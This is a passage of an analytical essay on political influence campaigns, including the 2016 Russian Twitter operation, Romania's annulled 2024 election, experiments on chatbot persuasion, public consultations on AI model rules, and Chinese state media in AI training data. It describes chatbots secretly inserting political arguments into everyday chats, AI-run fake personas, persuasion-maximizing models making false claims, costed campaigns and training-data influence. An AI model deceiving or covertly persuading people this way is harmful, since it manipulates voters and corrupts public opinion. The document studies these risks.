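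Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the same operation from the users' side, using data on 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details with researchers. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in three waves between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts the respondents followed and used Twitter's lists to identify posts from foreign influence operations.

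An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency in their Twitter timelines in the eight months before the 2016 election. Most had very few. One per cent of survey respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, though the median was zero, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

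The posts also largely missed the people whose votes were most in doubt. Strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents did.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Eady and colleagues asked the same people in April and October for their views on eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico and a ban on Muslims entering the country, and how far apart the two candidates seemed. People with more Russian posts in their timelines did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart.

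Exposure showed no clear relationship with voting either. The central estimate was that it lowered Trump's support among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Clinton would have won the election with Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which Trump took by about 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 points. Only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If the posts had no effect on anyone else, a rise of 0.78 points among users, the top of the interval, would be about 0.16 points across the whole electorate, too little to change the result in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

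Eady and colleagues' data can't exclude a moderate effect on attitudes. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the study could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that would be 6 points, which is more than most campaigns in the previous section achieved. The study's estimates were much smaller, around 0.05 standard deviations.

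The timing of the interviews also limits which effects they could detect. The last survey of attitudes ended before election day, when exposure to foreign posts peaked at about 24,000 across all the respondents' timelines. Earlier in the campaign, the daily total was roughly 2,000 to 10,000. If a post in June changed someone's mind for a week, an interview in October would miss it, along with anything that happened in the final days. Only the question about how people had voted covers election day, which corresponds to the moment that would count in a snapshot of values.

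An earlier study with much less data, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), also found no effect. It used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The respondents answered the same questions in October and November 2017. About 19 per cent had interacted with an IRA account, for instance by liking a post or following the account, but these interactions made up only 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

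Bail and colleagues measured six outcomes: two of hostility to the other party, two of political ideology, and two of which political accounts people followed. None changed detectably after contact with the IRA. However, the main analysis had to exclude everyone who had contact with an IRA account before the first interview, which left 44 people with new contact and 1,106 with none. A simple comparison of groups that size would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. A second analysis, covering February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people with contact and also detected no change, but it could use only one question, on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

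Both studies found that the people who saw the IRA's material were already committed. In Bail's sample, the best predictor of contact was how far a person's Twitter network leaned towards their own party. This may explain the lack of persuasion better than any weakness in the posts. If so, the result might not apply to a subject on which few people have taken sides, such as the moral status of computer programs.

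There is some evidence on the other side. In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found that the IRA's English-language tweets fell by 35 per cent on Russian public holidays, when its staff seem to have taken time off. Americans don't celebrate holidays such as Victory Day on 9 May, so the holidays work as a kind of natural experiment. The Democrats' chances in election betting markets were highest on those days, as one would expect if the trolls had been hurting Clinton.

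The method could detect effects that spread beyond Twitter, which the other studies could not. But the markets opened in November 2014, so there were only about 14 of these holidays before the election, and ordinary news on a few of them could produce the same pattern. Betting prices also reflect traders' expectations, which may change without any voter changing their mind. The result is a reason to keep the question open, though I would give it less weight than a study that followed individual voters.

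None of this work covers the whole Russian effort. Eady and colleagues looked only at Twitter and did not examine images or videos. They also could not study the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and released, which may have influenced voters through ordinary news coverage. IRA staff posing as activists also got real Americans to sign petitions and help organise rallies, successes that did not involve changing opinions.

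### Cheaper posts, uncertain persuasion

AI has made it much cheaper to write posts and run fake accounts. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its model Claude to manage more than 100 invented political personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each one should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone's views changed.

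The 2016 data suggest that a larger supply of posts would not have helped the IRA much. One per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the Russian material in the respondents' timelines, and by election day 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users. The IRA needed real people to pass its posts on. AI could help such a campaign more by holding long conversations with individuals, which seem to persuade better than posts do, than by writing more posts. It could also help by letting campaigners plant material in the data that later AI systems learn from, which needs no human audience.

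### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had been averaging about 5 per cent in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research centre. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right liberal, in a run-off on 8 December.

The Constitutional Court ordered a recount after a complaint from another candidate and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes that the country's defence council had discussed in November. On 6 December the Court took up the case again on its own initiative and unanimously annulled "the entire electoral process" (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024). International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) records that Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

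The recount had found no reason to overturn the figures, but the judges objected to how voters had come to make their choices. According to Radio Moldova's *Romania's Constitutional Court cancels 2024 presidential election*, they found that irregularities at every stage had distorted the free nature of the vote, given candidates unequal opportunities, and broken the rules on open campaigning and finance. The equivalent in a value freeze would be to throw out an accurate snapshot of people's values in the belief that a campaign had corrupted those values.

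Every candidate in the new election had to register again with at least 200,000 signatures, and the Constitutional Court's ruling left Georgescu free to stand (Pieńkowski, 2024, *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*). In March 2025, however, the election authorities rejected his candidacy and the Court upheld their decision. In the first round on 4 May, George Simion, the leader of a far-right party, came first with about 41 per cent. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May with about 54 per cent.

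### Established facts and open questions

There is good evidence of covert activity on TikTok. The domestic intelligence service's note described about 25,000 accounts that promoted Georgescu and became very active in the two weeks before the vote, as one would expect if persuasion fades quickly. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that TikTok told European regulators it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024. The number of networks does not show how many voters saw their posts or what difference the posts made.

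The campaign's finances were also suspicious. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing, but the notes described paid promotion on his behalf, and the Court cited breaches of the finance rules among its reasons for annulling the election.

Russia's role is still disputed. Marcel Ciolacu, who was then prime minister and had just been eliminated from the race, said the documents showed that Russian interference had "blatantly distorted" the result, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. The Court's reasons about fairness and finance could hold regardless of who was behind the accounts.

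The least certain question is whether the TikTok campaign won Georgescu the first round. A rise from 5 to 23 per cent would be far larger than any effect in the American experiments, but nobody has compared the votes of Romanians who saw the posts with those of Romanians who didn't, as Eady and colleagues did for the United States in 2016. There are also other explanations. In October the Court had disqualified Diana Șoșoacă, an extremist candidate, and Pieńkowski notes that her supporters then backed Georgescu. The polls may also have missed many of his voters. Simion's 41 per cent the following May suggests that a large far-right vote existed without Georgescu on the ballot, although the annulment may have added to it.

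### The cases in late 2026

Two years later, none of the legal proceedings had settled these questions. Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025) reported that the European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu an injunction in January 2025. The court declared his complaint inadmissible soon afterwards.

Georgescu's criminal trial opened in Bucharest on 9 September 2026, after Romania's High Court cleared the way in August, and a second hearing took place on 28 September. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) explains the charges against him, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. Prosecutors allege that immediately after the election was annulled, Georgescu and Potra discussed using men with military training to turn protests in the capital violent. These allegations concern his conduct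 after the annulment, so a conviction would not establish who promoted him on TikTok.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to find out whether the company had done enough to limit the risk of election interference. In October 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was still asking TikTok for large amounts of information and evidence. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has reached preliminary findings against TikTok on matters other than the Romanian election. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one from February 2026 about features that keep people scrolling, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announces a later one about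 recommendations that lead users down "rabbit holes".

### Rerunning a contaminated count

Romania could at least vote again, more than five months after the first attempt. If the campaign's effect faded with the 14-day half-life from the previous section, the delay alone would have reduced a 4-point shift in opinion in November to almost nothing by May. But a shift as durable as the one in Scotland would have affected the rerun too.

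The rerun could not show how Romanians would have voted in November without the campaign. By May, the leading candidate was off the ballot and voters had lived through months of argument about the annulment. This is tolerable for an election, because its purpose is to choose a president whom people accept now.

The designers of a snapshot of human values, by contrast, choose an early date to keep out the influence of later, more persuasive AI. If they discover that a campaign has contaminated the snapshot and take another one six months later, ordinary propaganda would have time to wear off, but the new snapshot would include six more months of AI influence. They could instead use records from before the campaign, provided that somebody had kept suitable ones and that the campaign had not begun earlier than anyone realised.

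Someone would also need the authority to declare a snapshot invalid, and using that authority can draw criticism. Lasconi, who might have won the run-off, called the annulment "trampling on democracy", according to OSW. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, stressed that the same judges had declined to annul the vote only four days earlier. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) reports general advice from its legal advisory body, the Venice Commission, that courts should annul elections only in certain circumstances and with several safeguards. The Commission did not rule on the Romanian facts.

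The ruling is still disputed. In November 2026 the Court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, defended it as not the only one of its kind in Europe, according to ACTMedia's *Constitutional Court's head* (2026). On the ruling's second anniversary, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Court, told Novacovici (2026), in *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*, that it remained a black stain on the Court's history. Statements by politicians and judges do not measure how much trust the public lost, but they suggest that people would be unlikely to accept a disputed snapshot just because an official body had cancelled and replaced it.

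That distrust may be more useful to a hostile state than the votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's social media campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Before a value freeze, a government that could not shift the world's values might still discredit the snapshot by running a campaign obvious enough for everyone to notice.

Fixing the grounds for annulment in advance would help, but they would have to depend on whether a campaign persuaded people, which takes a long time to measure. Russian posts appeared in the timelines of some 32 million people during the American election of 2016, which would count as serious contamination if reach were the only test. A study found no sign that those posts had changed votes, but it came out in January 2023, more than six years after the election. Romania's judges made their decision 12 days after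 the vote.

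## Persuasion by conversation: canvassers and AI models

The effects of advertisements fade within days, and Russia's covert posts in 2016 mostly reached people who were already committed. Conversation might change minds more deeply, and AI models can now hold millions of conversations at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared two ways of using a chatbot to persuade American voters. One open argument about a policy moved support for it by about 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of remarks slipped into everyday chats moved it by about one point. An AI model can therefore be very persuasive once someone agrees to discuss a subject with it, but a campaign before a freeze date would have to get millions of people to agree, and the effect would have to last until the snapshot.

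### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The best evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect comes from human canvassers. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County in Florida passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Activists who feared a backlash went door to door to talk to voters, using a method called deep canvassing. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested whether the method worked.

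The canvassers told each voter that there might be a vote on the law, asked for the voter's opinion and showed a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked about a time when people had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see how that experience resembled what transgender people go through. The visit took about ten minutes.

To measure the effect, Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing. They randomly divided the 1,825 who answered into two groups. Canvassers went to talk to one group about transgender people and to the other about recycling. The recycling visits were a placebo that let the researchers identify who in the second group would come to the door. They could then limit the comparison to the 501 people in both groups who did. The researchers surveyed these people again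 three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later, including a few questions about transgender people among dozens on other subjects.

The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The group that had talked about transgender people was still more accepting three months later.

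The effect on support for the law is less certain. It first appeared in the six-week survey, when the researchers began to explain the word "transgender", and measured 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws, which lowered support in both groups but left a gap between them. By three months the advertisement's effect had disappeared, and the gap was still 0.30 points. With only about 400 respondents, the gaps after the advertisement and at three months would narrowly fail a standard two-sided significance test.

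Talking to people at the door is not enough to explain these results, because Working America's canvassers did that too and had almost no effect near a general election. Broockman and Kalla also warn that attitudes to transgender people may have been less entrenched than attitudes to other minorities.

Later work suggests that the story voters hear matters more than the back-and-forth of a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite experiments by Kalla and Broockman that support "perspective-getting", in which voters hear about the experience of someone in the group. Chen and colleagues' first experiment also supports this. Some of its 5,198 participants watched a three-minute film of a teacher describing bright students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others discussed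 the same issue with a chatbot whose instructions drew on canvassers' training materials. Both moved opinion by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and both effects were still about 0.2 points five weeks later.

### What chatbots achieve with a willing listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of AI experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

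The researchers gave the models different instructions. Telling them to imitate deep canvassing worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so a campaign would gain little from collecting personal data.

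Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

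A campaign would not need the cooperation of a leading AI company. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model.

Findings differ on how much the conversation itself adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a chatbot when people had to watch them.

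Chatbots have an advantage over people who argue by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Models limited to human typing speed and the length of the debaters' messages did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can deliver in 15 minutes. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts, at least in text conversations between strangers.

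In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. That corresponds to a half-life of 20 to 24 days, compared with about four days for television advertising in the 2000 presidential race. If the whole effect kept fading at that rate, about 1 per cent would be left after five months, but the 2026 follow-up found 14 per cent after five months or more. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that most of the effect fades within a few months and a small part lasts much longer. A campaigner using chatbots could therefore start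 weeks before the freeze date.

### Opinions, facts and values

A snapshot might also record which candidates people prefer, and AI conversations have changed those preferences too. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran in three countries, short chats moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. This happened even shortly before the 2024 American presidential election. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

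There is also good evidence that AI can change factual beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Other researchers have used AI to make people believe conspiracy theories.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that the fact-heavy conversations that work best on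 opinions are less effective at getting people to act. AI persuasion could therefore still influence a snapshot based on behaviour, but campaigners might need different methods.

Values are harder to change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) defines them as goals that apply across many situations and that people rank against one another, such as personal success and loyalty to others. A person's ranking usually takes years to change, but which values guide a particular decision depends on what has just come to mind.

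Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, some participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or promote any value. Even so, people who talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. The difference almost disappeared by the next dilemma. A shift this brief could still enter a snapshot if people answered its questions right after talking to an AI model, as they would if a model conducted the interviews.

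Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found a longer-lasting change. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences, and 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one or the other. A harmful act would produce a better overall result in only half the dilemmas, which let the researchers estimate separately how strongly each person objected to causing harm and how much they cared about results. Each chatbot strengthened people's commitment to the principle it argued from, and much of the effect remained two weeks later.

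Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusion about a case without adopting the principle behind it. A second experiment, with 274 people, offers some evidence of a wider change. The rule-based chatbot appeared to make people less willing to support policies they had not discussed with it, such as compulsory organ donation. The other chatbot had no such effect. But the result for the rule-based chatbot comes from a statistical model of indirect effects, and participants rated the policies in the same session as the conversation.

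Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an effect that also lasted two weeks. They measured judgments of particular scenarios, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, rather than the broader values the title mentions. Their participants were 53 young people recruited at one university. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was severe and for severity when it was lenient. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but the researchers say further analysis ruled this out as the explanation. Two weeks later, they found no overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

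People may be easier to persuade through a value they already hold. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with chatbots that used the same facts but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People whose values matched the framing tended to be persuaded, while the others tended to move in the opposite direction. The study was exploratory and covered only one issue, but its result fits the campaign for Proposition 22, which appealed to a belief in drivers' freedom that many voters already had.

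The table compares how long the different effects lasted. The units differ, so it is the change within each row that matters.

| What changed | Study | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Share of people supporting a policy | Chen and colleagues | about 13 points | about 5 points after five weeks |
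| Concern for results in moral dilemmas, difference between the two chatbots | Lyu and colleagues | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Weight on personal over social values | Rahman and colleagues | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | near zero by the next task |

None of these AI experiments shows a lasting change in how people rank their general values. The Miami conversations come closer, because warmth towards a group of people is more basic than an opinion about a law. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, which still had detectable effects four weeks later. A campaign to change values might therefore be possible, but there is much better evidence that opinions can be changed.

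### A public that can ignore the message

Almost all of these participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and then discussed whatever subject the researchers chose. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure only acceptance. They may also overestimate acceptance, because Chen and colleagues found that people on a paid survey site engaged more with the chatbot than people who came to it through an advertisement.

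Velez and colleagues tried to measure both steps. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about work and money.

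Openings were still rare, and after five weeks only a third of these users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service, which raised the proportion to 60 per cent by the end of the eight weeks. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Among users who received the argument because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical hidden argument contained 54 words about basic income, while the chatbot in the open conversation wrote 212. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was about three times the average. Users chose when to raise such subjects, so this is not a fair experimental comparison,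 but it would fit an effect that fades quickly.

Users who got the hidden arguments also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing customers would discourage companies from using hidden arguments, and that outsiders could detect them by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. The commercial risk might deter companies less before a value freeze, because a company might accept losing some customers if the opinions it promoted would guide a powerful AI for decades.

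Open conversations might also become more common as the freeze approached. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. But a value freeze would probably be major news worldwide, and many people would ask a chatbot what to think about it, starting the kind of conversation that persuades best.

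### What it would cost

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of getting someone to talk to a chatbot. With an ordinary advertisement on Meta's social networks, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering people a dollar to take part reduced the cost to $2.64, and a paid survey site charged $2.39. Running the AI model accounted for about five cents, so nearly all the money went on attracting people.

The researchers estimate that the chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each person still persuaded after five weeks, compared with $100 for video advertising. However, they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of their effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per person, far less than the chatbot.

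These figures can still give a rough price for a pre-freeze campaign. Suppose that a country has 100 million adults, and that:

1. Each conversation costs $2.64, however many the campaign buys.
2. Nobody has more than one conversation, and the campaign spreads them evenly over the four weeks before the freeze date.
3. A conversation raises support for a policy by 13 points among the people who have it, and 5 points remain after five weeks. This gives a half-life of about 25 days, so with steady decay an average of 9 points would remain on the freeze date.
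4. These people respond like the survey participants, everyone else's opinion stays the same, and nobody campaigns for the other side.

| People who talk to the chatbot | Cost | Change in national opinion on the freeze date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 million | $3.3 million | 0.1 points |
| 10 million | $26 million | 0.9 points |
| 50 million | $132 million | 4.5 points |

The first row assumes that every adult sees the paid advertisement and responds at the rate in Chen and colleagues' test, where 102 of the 8,253 people who saw it messaged the chatbot. The other rows are more speculative. Most people would ignore an offer of one dollar, so the campaign would have to pay more to reach half the country. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 per cent of its size in the survey, the last row would fall from 4.5 points to 0.6.

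If all the conversations took place on the last day, nearly the full 13 points would remain, and each person persuaded would cost about $20. If the conversations took place five weeks earlier, the cost per person persuaded would be $53.

Even $132 million is less than the companies behind Proposition 22 raised for that one California ballot measure. At the same price per conversation, reaching half of the world's roughly six billion adults would cost about $8 billion, which several governments and companies could afford.

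The owner of a popular chatbot would not have to buy people's attention. At five cents each, 50 million openly persuasive conversations would cost it $2.5 million, if that many users were willing. If it instead used hidden arguments and half the country's adults used its product, the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured would change national opinion by half a point, though their margin of error includes zero, so the true effect could be zero. AI companies would therefore have the cheapest access to the public before a freeze, and one of them might also be building the AI that the snapshot was meant to guide.

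## Public consultations on AI behaviour and attempts to shape training data

AI developers already ask the public how their models should behave, and the answers sometimes change the published rules. The models also learn from text that anyone can put online. A snapshot of human values might draw on both the consultations and the online text. Nobody seems to have organised a campaign to sway the consultations, but states already fill parts of the training data with their own views. One pro-Russian network is suspected of publishing in bulk so that AI models will absorb its claims.

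### Who the developers asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model and vote on them. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, which overlapped by about half with those its staff had written. In another early exercise, this one with OpenAI, 1,000 Americans helped set priorities between values such as honesty and harmlessness, according to a transcript published by PDIS, a digital team in Taiwan's government.

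OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later consultation on the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant was given between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had picked requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply.

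A separate AI model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI warns that this model had been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes how OpenAI responded to participants' preferences. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political material for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political material to particular readers, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for adults. The participants had compared replies to one request at a time,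 so they had little reason to think about what a campaign could do with millions of such replies. If OpenAI had simply followed their preferences, it would have made political campaigns by chatbot easier to run.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the company updated the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, partly in response to the consultation.

The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined people's reasons. It used criteria that the original participants had written or rated, such as "present arguments on both sides", with ratings from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The researchers then asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new replies. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers released the data as a tool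 for studying disagreement, and warn that it does not represent what everyone wants from AI.

### Why nobody seems to have campaigned

No organised attempt to sway any of these exercises seems to have come to light. OpenAI's account of its 2025 consultation doesn't mention one, but it doesn't describe checking for one either.

The simplest explanation is that outsiders could not join. OpenAI chose the participants and announced the exercise only when it published the results, so campaigners had no date to work towards and no form to fill in. If a movement had 10,000 committed members among a billion adults who read English, a random sample of 1,000 of those adults would include an average of 0.01 members.

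A campaign that did get people into the sample could have had a large effect, because an average of only about 17 people gave their views on each request. If three campaigners rate a criterion at −10 and the other 14 people rate it at 5, the average falls from 5 to about 2.4.

Inviting the participants prevents this kind of infiltration, but it doesn't prevent persuasion. If a campaign changed the minds of a fifth of the public, about a fifth of a representative sample would hold the new view.

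The low stakes would also have discouraged campaigners. OpenAI wasn't bound by the answers, and it said it was less likely to change rules that had more authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from several departments approve the final text. Even a campaign that swayed the whole sample would only have given OpenAI's staff a proposal to consider. This is consistent with the censuses in Bosnia, where ethnic quotas made the count worth fighting over, and Northern Ireland, where the count decided much less.

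Any change a campaign won might also have been short-lived. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so a group that disliked one version could press for changes to the next.

Lack of publicity is a weaker explanation, since OpenAI's rules were public and a group could have lobbied over them at any time. There was less to lobby over at other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed public rules for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers.

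The consultations are therefore weak evidence against the prediction that a freeze date would provoke campaigns. Participants were invited and little was at stake. Either condition would be enough to explain the lack of campaigns, and neither might apply to a value freeze. OpenAI's open channels would be a better test. OpenAI says that many changes to the Model Spec have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, which an organised group could use to send thousands of similar comments.

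Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026, and public argument about such documents increased afterwards. In August the legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, called them alignment's "highest-leverage point". In September Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, criticised the constitution in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026) for treating Claude's possible consciousness as an open question. He also called for urgent public debate and shared norms on how companies draft these documents. In October Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, profiled the ethicists involved for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site.

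These critics tried to influence the companies and the public debate rather than organise people to answer a survey. That makes sense while a company's staff write the rules. If the rules came from a snapshot of everyone's values, they would have more reason to try to change the public's values.

### State media in the training data

Anyone can publish text that an AI model might learn from, without being invited. Governments have the biggest advantage because they already publish a lot of news for free, while many newspapers restrict access to theirs.

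*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this effect in China. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then looked for long runs of the same words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training AI models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword.

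Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies or quotations elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would fail to block most of the material.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a model anyone can download. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. The scripts themselves therefore seem to matter, beyond any tendency of Chinese writers to be more positive about China. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, so the same articles might affect a model with more Chinese training much less.

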